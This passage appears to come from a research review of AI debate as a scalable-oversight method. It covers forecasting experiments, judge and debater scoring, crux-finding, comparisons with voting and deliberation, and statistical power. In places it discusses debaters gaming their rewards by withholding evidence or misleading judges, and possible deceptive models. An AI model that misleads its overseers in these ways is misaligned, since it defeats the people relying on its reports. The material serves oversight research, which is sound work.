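The researchers compared the forecasts with Polymarket's prices using the probability that each source gave to the market's favourite. Readers can calculate the averages below from the researchers' published event-by-event figures.

| Forecast | Average chance given to the favourite | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 separate forecasts | 63% | 0.184 |
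| Average of four group consensuses | 64% | 0.176 |
| Market price | 68% | 0.165 |

Deliberation improved the Brier score by 0.008. If the 44 events were independent, the 95% interval for that improvement would run from about 0.003 to 0.013, but they are linked. France was the favourite in six of them, and Spain and England in five each, so a group that underrated Spain would lose accuracy on five events because of one mistake.

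Favourites also won 35 of the 44 events (80%), more than any of the three sources had forecast on average. Almost anything that raised the forecasts would therefore have improved the scores. Deliberation raised the averaged forecasts by a mean of 1.1 percentage points, and simply adding that amount to each of them would have produced nearly half the gain. About 70% of the gain came from the 12 group-stage questions, and the favourite won in 11 of those.

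The paper reports a *p*-value of 2 × 10⁻⁸¹ for the advantage of deliberation, but that test compares resamples of the same forecasts, so it doesn't show how well the method would do at another tournament. The event-by-event test gives a *p*-value of 0.0016, but it still treats the events as independent. Because there are only 44 events and they are linked, the results can support the claim that deliberation helped at this World Cup, but not a reliable estimate of how much it helps in general.

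They provide even weaker evidence that the models matched the market. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found no significant difference between the models and the market, but the 95% interval for the market's lead runs from about −0.01 to 0.03, so that lead could be nearly four times the gain from deliberation. Small contests also often misrank forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an analysis in which a forecaster with deliberately added noise beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

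Gemini's own forecasts were more accurate than the group's consensus, although nobody could have known beforehand that Gemini would be the best of the three. In two of the team's other studies, on counting disks in a jar and reviewing papers, groups of copies of the same model gained nothing from deliberating. The World Cup study did not include such groups. In the jar study, models improved more when they talked than when they only saw one another's numbers.

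### People arguing about the future

The best-known evidence on human forecasters comes from tournaments that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded between 2011 and 2015. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, five university groups competed to predict hundreds of geopolitical events, and the lowest Brier score won. One group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers online. A typical question, quoted in *Compromising improves forecasting*, was whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through January 2012.

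The project had some volunteers work in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues cite its results among the evidence that social interaction can improve group estimates, but they also cite studies in which interaction led people to copy one another and become less accurate.

Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan (2021) later had 193 people each answer eight unresolved geopolitical questions, in groups of about five or about 25 (*Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online*). Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues list this experiment among several studies that support using many small discussion groups. As in the repliCATS workshops on replication, the people who talked also made the forecasts.

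Argument has had much less effect on forecasts about the distant future. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

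The groups still finished far apart. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a lesser catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament.

In a follow-up project focused on AI, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other.

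Scientists who try this method on their own theories also report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said beliefs had shifted, 24% said beliefs had not shifted, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

The groups' failure to agree does not show that the arguments were useless, because nobody yet knows which group was closer to the truth about 2100. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so their short-term record gives a judge no reason to trust one group over the other. Researchers who want to score debates therefore need questions that resolve much sooner than 2100.

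### Scoring the judge when the better argument loses

An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, so the side with the better evidence will sometimes predict the wrong outcome. Experimenters therefore cannot treat the side whose prediction came true as the honest one, a problem that also arises in debates about unproved conjectures.

They can score the judge's probability instead. The expected Brier score of a judge who says *p* when the real chance is *q* can be written as

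(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term is unavoidable luck, and it cancels when the same judge gives a probability before the debate (*p*₀) and after it (*p*₁). The expected gain is

(*p*₀ − *q*)² − (*p*₁ − *q*)²

Suppose the real chance of an event is 70% and a debate moves the judge's estimate from 50% to 70%. The judge's expected Brier score improves by 0.2² = 0.04, but on a single question it improves by 0.16 if the event happens and worsens by 0.24 if it doesn't. An experiment would need about 165 such questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, or about 660 if the debate only moved the judge from 60% to 70%.

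Market prices are a less noisy measure. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, checked 2,088 pairs of Polymarket prices from before and after a piece of news. At every level of probability, the average later price was within a percentage point of the average earlier price. If prices behave this way, a later price can stand in for the outcome when scoring a judge. In the example above, the market might move from 70% to either 65% or 75% within a month. The judge's gain would then be 0.02 or 0.06, which still averages 0.04 but varies far less.

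This method also shortens the wait, but the experimenters have to keep the debaters from quoting the current price and assume that the market's later price is accurate. It can't be used for open research questions that nobody trades on.

### Rewarding the debaters

Training debaters requires a reward for them as well as a score for the judge. The original proposal rewards whichever debater the judge prefers. For a forecast, the "yes" debater could receive the judge's final probability and the "no" debater the remainder, so if the judge says 70%, they would receive 0.7 and 0.3. Both would have a reason to persuade the judge, and the reward would be only as reliable as the judge.

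Rewarding the debater whose side matches the outcome would be worse. The debaters can't affect whether the event happens, so they would have no reason to argue well.

The persuasion tournament suggests a third option, which is to reward debaters for making someone else more accurate. The judge would state a probability after each turn, and the score of the debater who had just spoken would equal the change in the judge's accuracy. In this example, the real chance is 70% and the judge starts at 50%.

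| Turn | Judge now says | Reward if it happens | Reward if it does not | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" debater | 80% | 0.21 | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| "No" debater | 70% | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The two debaters argue in opposite directions, but both expect a positive reward because each moves the judge's forecast closer to 70%. Who gains on this question still depends on the outcome, so a single reward is not evidence of honesty. Over many questions, debaters should earn more for helpful arguments than for misleading ones.

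Under this scheme, however, the "yes" debater would earn more by arguing against its own side if the real chance were only 30%. A debater might also hold back evidence until its opponent had misled the judge, then earn a larger reward for correcting the judge. The experimenters would have to choose between debaters who reliably defend their sides and debaters who are rewarded for accuracy.

Experimenters can assess honesty separately from forecast accuracy by checking the debaters' statements against the source documents. This will reveal a misquoted report or an invented statistic whatever happens later, so lucky or unlucky forecasts would not affect the honesty measure.

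### Finding the point in dispute

A debate about whether an airline will go bankrupt could cover dozens of facts, but the judge has time for only a few. Ideally, the debaters would focus on cruxes, the sub-questions whose answers would change the forecast. In the adversarial collaboration on AI, researchers worked with human experts to look for cruxes. Experiments on AI debate would need to test whether models can find them.

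In October 2026, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, compared the cruxes that a model predicted with the points on which its forecasts really differed. They used 59 games from a US college basketball tournament and 15 questions from Metaculus. For each basketball game, the procedure was:

1. A model read six scouting reports, three on each team, and listed the facts on which it expected forecasts of the game to disagree.
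2. The same model made nine separate forecasts, each from a different pairing of one report per team.
3. The model compared every pair of forecasts and listed the factual questions on which they took different sides.
4. Another model scored how similar the cruxes were, and a clustering program grouped those that asked the same thing in different words.

Only 13.4% of the resulting groups contained both predicted and discovered cruxes, compared with 39.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. On Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%, although the model making the predictions there had not seen the search results that the forecasters used.

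Reber and colleagues describe the predictions as doing worse than a random shuffle. The shuffle shows how much overlap to expect if both lists came from the same pool of cruxes, not how well a random guess would do. The low overlap means that the two lists were about different things.

For one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but the forecasts differed over facts such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Asking the model for more specific predictions narrowed this gap by about a third. The model came closer when it read a single finished forecast than when it predicted in advance, but it still missed many of the cruxes.

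These results suggest making several independent forecasts before a debate and choosing the topic from their disagreements. Independent forecasters have no reason to disagree unless they read the evidence differently, whereas debaters with assigned sides will contest almost anything. Many of the discovered cruxes also concern events that have already happened, so a judge could check them during the debate.

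But a disagreement may be trivial. Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, whether the disputed fact would change the forecast or barely affect it. They also used mostly small models and have not tested whether the cruxes help a person forecast.

Dai and colleagues measured importance directly, for cruxes that would be settled by future events. They define a crux's value as the expected reduction in uncertainty about the main question:

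value = *H*(*p*) − [*r* × *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *r*) × *H*(*p*₀)]

Here *p* is the current probability of the main event, *r* is the probability that the answer to the crux is "yes", and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities of the main event after a "yes" and a "no". *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at certainty. Suppose the main event has a 50% chance, and a crux that is equally likely to be answered "yes" or "no" would move that to 70% or 30%. Either answer would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.88, so the crux is worth 0.12 bits.

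The researchers had eight models propose one crux for each of 293 Polymarket questions, then estimated each crux's value from how much the market price moved when it resolved. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. The price change at a random moment gave 0.007 bits, and the change at the best moment in hindsight gave 0.129. From a starting price of 50%, these values correspond to moves of about 7, 5 and 21 percentage points. Even the best models were only slightly better than chance at finding what would move the market.

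Three other models made better forecasts when they were told how Claude's cruxes had turned out, and their average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. These models knew part of the future, so the improvement is an upper estimate of what debating the same cruxes could achieve before their outcomes were known.

Small differences in a crux's wording had large effects on its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one Polymarket question was whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude proposed asking whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed asking whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The price moved sharply after the arrests, giving Claude's crux a score of 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had reacted, so DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits.

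## Comparing debate with rival methods on the same questions

Researchers have tested deliberation on forecasting questions, critics on code, and debate on obscure facts. These results can't show which method works best, because the questions, models and judges all differed. A fair comparison would give every method the same questions, models, documents and judge, and vary only the steps between the question and the verdict. The right answers could come from invented worlds, withheld research, unpublished results or future events.

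### Six arms

Suppose each method may use up to six statements from strong models. The experiment could then have six arms:

| Arm | What the strong models do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | nothing | the judge |
| Consultancy | one model makes six statements for one answer | the judge |
| One critique | one model proposes an answer and another criticises it | the judge |
| Independent votes | six models answer separately | the majority |
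| Deliberation | three models answer, read one another's answers and revise | the majority |
| Debate | two models make three statements each for opposing answers | the judge |

For forecasts and unpublished results, the experimenters would average the models' probabilities instead of counting votes. For research mathematics, the models would vote on whether a given proof is correct, because two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely match.

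Independent votes and deliberation have no judge, so they measure how often developers would be right if they trusted the strong models. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) similarly distinguishes debate that helps a judge assess answers from debate that helps models produce them. A vote may be more accurate than debate and still be useless for oversight, because models that share a misconception or a reason to mislead will vote the same way. The experimenters could add a version in which the judge reads the six separate answers before deciding.

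A model judge can rule on the same question in every arm if it starts fresh each time. People remember what they have read, so each arm needs different human judges.

Experimenters should also check that every transcript fits in the models' context windows, which limit how much text a model can read at once. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found that long discussions had overflowed some windows without warning. Deliberation had scored 1.8 points below voting, and fixing the overflow brought it level.

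### Matched compute

Three models that debate for three rounds write nine answers, while a single model writes one. If the group does better, the debate may have helped, or the extra computation alone may explain the improvement. Researchers separate these explanations by giving the rival method a similar amount of computation.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison could match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, number of independent attempts, and tool use. Hardly any experiment can match all six, so researchers should choose which to match before they see the results.

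Debate and its rivals don't have to receive exactly equal amounts of the chosen resource. To show that debate beats a rival, the experimenters must give the rival at least as much as debate gets. To show that debate has no advantage, they need only find a rival that does as well with no more. The critique arm can therefore use fewer statements than debate. If it matches debate with two statements instead of six, debate's other four were unnecessary.

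Matching the number of written answers still favours deliberation, because its participants also read one another's messages. If *K* models talk for *T* rounds and reread only the latest messages, an equal token budget would pay for this many independent answers:

*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

Here *r* is the share of the tokens in a single attempt that the model writes, as opposed to reads. For three models, three rounds and *r* = 0.5, the result is

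9 + 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 15

so the vote should have 15 answers, not nine. In a judged debate, the experimenters should also count the text that the judge reads.

### Deliberation against a simple vote

Most experiments with matched compute test deliberation, which the researchers usually call multi-agent debate. In two of them, deliberation did slightly better than voting. *MADIAVE* (2025) had models infer unstated product attributes, and *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. In other experiments, voting did as well as deliberation or better.

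| Experiment | Questions | Basis of the match | Deliberation | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate or Vote*, Qwen2.5 7B | seven benchmarks | five models each; the vote uses fewer calls | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| *Debate or Vote*, Llama 3.1 8B | seven benchmarks | five models each; the vote uses fewer calls | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| *MADIAVE* | product attributes | ten calls | 87.9% | 86.7% |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | similar estimated processing time | 70.0% | 68.7% |
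| Ferreira and colleagues | four benchmarks | nine written answers | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | MMLU-Pro | total tokens | 56.7% | 58.1% |

The differences are small, and some depend on details of the experiment. In the Qwen row, the whole gap comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and deliberation 76%. Without arithmetic, voting averages 73.2% and deliberation 73.4%.

Wunderlich and colleagues tried many settings on 1,000 questions and reported the best one for each method. If one method was right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, the standard error on deliberation's 1.3-point lead would be about 1.4 points. Mixture-of-agents, a related method in which models combine one another's answers in layers, scored higher, at 71.4%.

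Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 models. The deliberating groups only tied with the voters, even though they used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because they kept rereading the discussion. This is good evidence that deliberation had no advantage on those tasks.

Reading messages leaves a model fewer tokens for reasoning, which matters most when the token limit is tight. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, gave each model a fixed number of tokens for both reading and reasoning. If the limit is 2,000 tokens and the question and instructions take 300, a model voting alone has 1,700 left for reasoning. If it also reads four 300-token messages, it has only 500. Voting matched or beat deliberation in 93% of 980 comparisons, but the gap nearly disappeared when the limit was generous.

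A single model that keeps working on a question can also be a strong rival to debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that deliberation among small models used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting each model correct itself, and was no more accurate. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that one model generally matched or beat five kinds of multi-agent system when both had the same number of thinking tokens.

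Debate's gains can look very large when it isn't compared with methods that use the same amount of compute. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave groups of models logic puzzles about people who tell the truth, lie or do either. On puzzles with four people, the group's accuracy rose from 17% before the discussion to 69% after it. But by the end each model had answered about ten prompts instead of one, so the discussion itself may account for only part of the gain.

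Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies of groups of models. Among the comparisons that also included a vote or similar baseline, the groups beat a single answer in 123. In 53 of those 123, the stronger baseline matched or beat the groups. Across all comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the groups scored 4.2 points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average probably overstates the case against groups.

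These results mostly come from small models. Ferreira and colleagues chose them because stronger models get nearly everything right on these benchmarks, which leaves little room for any method to help. Stronger models might deliberate better on harder questions.

### What the messages contribute

If all the models have the same material, their messages can't add information, though they may help the models use what they have. In a judged debate, the debaters often have information that the judge lacks, so the voting results don't apply directly.

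Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this difference with a puzzle about choosing among four candidates. All five models saw the same four clues favouring the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six clues favouring the right one. Voting was unlikely to pick the right candidate because most of the models favoured the wrong one.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 independent answers from models with partial clues, then a vote | 1.0% |
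| Deliberation among models with partial clues | 18.2% |
| Deliberation with messages from other puzzles | 24.8% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| One model with all the clues | 92.5% |

Deliberation easily beat voting at almost the same cost, but it did worse than guessing. Comparing only those two methods would have made deliberation look like a success. The single model's result with all the clues shows that the puzzle was easy once the evidence was combined. This is another reason to let the judge who answers alone read everything the debaters can.

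The irrelevant messages are a placebo, which shows how much models gain just from having more text and another chance to answer. On MMLU-Pro, deliberation scored 56.7% with real messages and 55.0% with irrelevant ones. A debate experiment could include a similar placebo by giving the judge a debate about a different question. The placebo would be crude because the judge would notice the change of subject, but it could show whether a second chance to answer is enough to raise accuracy.

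### When the consultant has to lie

Consultancy is easier for debate to beat when consultants must defend the wrong answer half the time. How much better this makes debate look depends on the judge and the consultant.

Suppose a judge accepts a true answer 90% of the time when a consultant argues for it, and a false answer 60% of the time. If the consultant defends the right answer on a share *c* of the questions, the judge's accuracy is

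0.9*c* + 0.4(1 − *c*)

When the consultant is assigned its answer, *c* is 0.5 and the judge scores 65%. If the same judge scores 75% after a debate, debate seems ten percentage points better. But if the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, the judge scores 85% with the consultant, and debate is ten points worse. The two methods tie when the consultant is right 70% of the time.

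The judge and the arguments were equally good in both comparisons. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that beating assigned consultancy only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Letting consultants choose which answer to defend doesn't solve the problem, because today's models are mostly truthful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to over 90% of a sample of mathematics questions, but a future deceptive model might not, and nobody knows *c* for an open problem.

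### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose to measure how much a method rewards a model for telling the truth. They have a model argue for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another, and compare how far it persuades the judge. The agent score difference is

ln *p*(true) − ln *p*(false)

where *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing a model argue for that. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A positive score means that honesty pays better than lying.

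A judge can be accurate without providing any oversight. Suppose a judge believes everything a consultant tells it, and the consultant is right 90% of the time. The judge is then 90% accurate, but the agent score difference is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0, because the judge would have believed a lie just as fully.

The researchers tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and stronger models, some with calculators, argued for the answers. The researchers used squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite scores. Their formula then simplifies to 2[*p*(true) − *p*(false)], which runs from −2 to 2.

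| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Direct answering | 1.24 |
| One unopposed argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions from the judge, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

For direct answering, the researchers scored a model by how far the judge already agreed with it. A score of 1.24 means the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 81%. Debate raised this to about 84–86%, a modest gain from a small test with one judge. Consultancy's poor result is more striking. Letting the judge question the consultant seems to have made the judge easier to mislead.

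The agent score difference doesn't suit questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Suppose an event has a real chance *q*, and the judge gives it a probability *p* after a debate. Averaged over the two possible outcomes, the logarithmic score is

(2*q* − 1) × ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

If the real chance *q* is 0.7, an accurate judge who says 70% scores 0.34 on average, while an overconfident one who says 99% scores 1.84. Forecasting tests should therefore use the Brier score or log loss, which reward judges for stating the real chance.

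### Cooperating instead of competing

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) describes an alternative to debate. Two strong models that disagree look for the crux of their disagreement, examine the evidence and may change their positions. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads the discussion and decides.

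The researchers tested it on three benchmarks with two pairs of strong models, each with two judges. They used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that one model in the pair answered correctly and the other incorrectly.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two separate cases | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate model in each pair, with no judge | 64.6% |

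Choosing between the two models' answers at random would have scored 50%, so on average debate did not help these weak judges choose. But the collaborative method also did slightly worse than trusting the better model. Its lead over debate ranged from 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. Stronger judges of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did about three points better with debate.

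The judge contributed very little. The two models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it almost never caught a wrong answer that both models had settled on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and acknowledge that the method is as vulnerable as debate to a dishonest one. The method belongs in the comparison as deliberation with a judge added at the end, and the experimenters should include some runs in which one participant is told to deceive.

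### How many questions a comparison needs

Many of the differences described here are between one and five points, and small experiments can't detect them reliably. A common target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. When two methods answer the same questions, the number of questions needed is about

*n* = 7.85 × (*σ* / *δ*)²

where *δ* is the average difference between their scores, *σ* is the standard deviation of the difference from question to question, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)².

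In Schneider and Schramm's forecasting trial, deliberation among different models improved log loss by 0.020 when the models had the same background facts. The differences had a standard deviation of about 0.117, so detecting that gain again would take about 270 questions, more than the 202 in the trial. When the models had separate facts, the standard deviation was about 0.237, and detecting a gain of 0.020 would take about 1,100 questions.

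For accuracy, the important quantity is *d*, the share of questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong:

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

If exactly one of the two methods is right on 20% of the questions (*d* = 20%) and debate is five points more accurate overall, then debate alone is right on 12.5% of the questions and the rival alone is right on 7.5%. Detecting this difference takes about 620 questions. With only 100 questions, the true difference would have to be about 12 points to be detected.

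More wins and losses that cancel out make a difference harder to detect. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports many such cancellations between debate and voting. If two methods are 70% and 75% accurate and their errors are unrelated, *d* is

0.70 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 40%

and the experiment needs about 1,250 questions. An experiment with different human judges in each arm needs about 1,250 verdicts per arm for the same reason.

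Methods that seldom change an answer are also hard to test. In Qian's experiments on opinion questions, models kept their original choice in 92% to 97% of comparisons. If deliberation changed whether the answer was correct on only 8% of factual questions, it could not raise accuracy by more than eight percentage points, and detecting a one-point gain would take about 6,300 questions.

All these figures assume that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of *m*, and the differences between methods have a correlation *ρ* within each group, the experimenters should multiply the number of questions by

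1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

| Difference to detect | Independent questions | Groups of 5, *ρ* = 0.2 | Groups of 20, *ρ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 in log loss, *σ* = 0.117 | 270 | 480 | 1,290 |
| 0.020 in log loss, *σ* = 0.237 | 1,100 | 1,980 | 5,290 |
| 5 points of accuracy, *d* = 20% | 620 | 1,120 | 2,980 |

A group might be all the questions about one invented world or one election. Adding questions to existing groups soon stops helping, so the experimenters need more groups. With three invented worlds and a correlation of 0.2 between results on questions about the same world, even an unlimited number of questions provides no more evidence than 3 / 0.2 = 15 independent ones.

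Comparing debate with five rivals also raises the risk of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by five, which increases the number of questions needed by about half, from 620 to about 920. Trying many versions of debate and reporting the best raises the risk further. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search through 20 designs with no real advantage, and an analysis that ignored the search produced a false positive 24.6% of the time. The experimenters should choose the design using one set of questions and test it on another.

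Only invented worlds and forecasting questions are plentiful enough for this comparison. Refereeing 620 solutions at the pace of the second First Proof batch would take about 950 expert-days. Producing 620 unpublished comparisons of research ideas, at 110 hours each, would take experts about 68,000 hours.

### Do rankings carry over?

Questions with ready-made answers are much easier to get than those whose answers are slow or expensive to obtain, so it would help to know whether methods rank in the same order on both. Comparing the rankings would be one way to measure whether results generalize. There seems to be no published experiment that runs the same methods on both kinds of question. Several studies do run the same methods on different benchmarks with ready-made answers, and the rankings often change from one benchmark to another.

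Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared votes before and after deliberation for ten teams of three models.

| Task | Teams that improved | Teams that got worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 6 | 4 | +0.3 points |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 3 | 7 | −3.4 points |
| Common sense | 0 | 10 | −3.4 points |

Deliberation raised the score of a team of one Llama and two Mistral models by 3.8 points on mathematics but lowered it by 12.0 on general knowledge. Someone who had tested that team only on mathematics could have wrongly recommended deliberation for general knowledge too.

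Ferreira and colleagues compared a single answer, repeated independent answers and two kinds of deliberation on five tasks. Repeated answers came first on three tasks. Plain deliberation came first on the other two, but by 0.3 points or less, so much of the change in ranking across tasks was between methods that were practically tied.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate outperformed assigned consultancy on every type of task they tested, but outperformed direct answering on only some. The comparison with consultancy may therefore be the most likely to hold on other tasks, but the least useful for deciding whether to use debate.

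Two equally good methods will swap places half the time by chance, so a test of generalization should compare the size of debate's lead, not just the order of the methods. It could work as follows:

1. Choose about 20 pairings of debaters and judges, and fix the prompts and budgets for every arm.
2. Run all the arms on several hundred invented worlds, and record debate's lead over each rival for each pairing.
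3. Use these leads to predict the leads on forecasting questions, and publish the predictions.
4. Run the same arms on at least 620 unresolved forecasting questions, store the verdicts and wait.
5. Compare the predicted leads with the actual ones.

If invented worlds are a good guide, the pairings that benefit most from debate there should also benefit most on the forecasts. Using the invented-world results to predict debate's lead on the forecasts should at least be more accurate than assuming the same lead for every pairing. Twenty pairings would give about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6 between the two sets of results. If half the variation in the forecasting results were noise, that correlation would appear as only 0.42, and the test would need about 40 pairings for the same chance of detecting it. Every pairing can use the same forecasting questions, so adding pairings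 would require more computation but no extra waiting.

Refereed proofs and unpublished results are too scarce to rank all the methods, but they could reveal a large failure. With 39 graded solutions and *d* at 20%, an experiment would have 80% power only if the two methods differed by at least about 18 points. Researchers should therefore use these proofs and results to check the biggest lead found in the cheaper tests.
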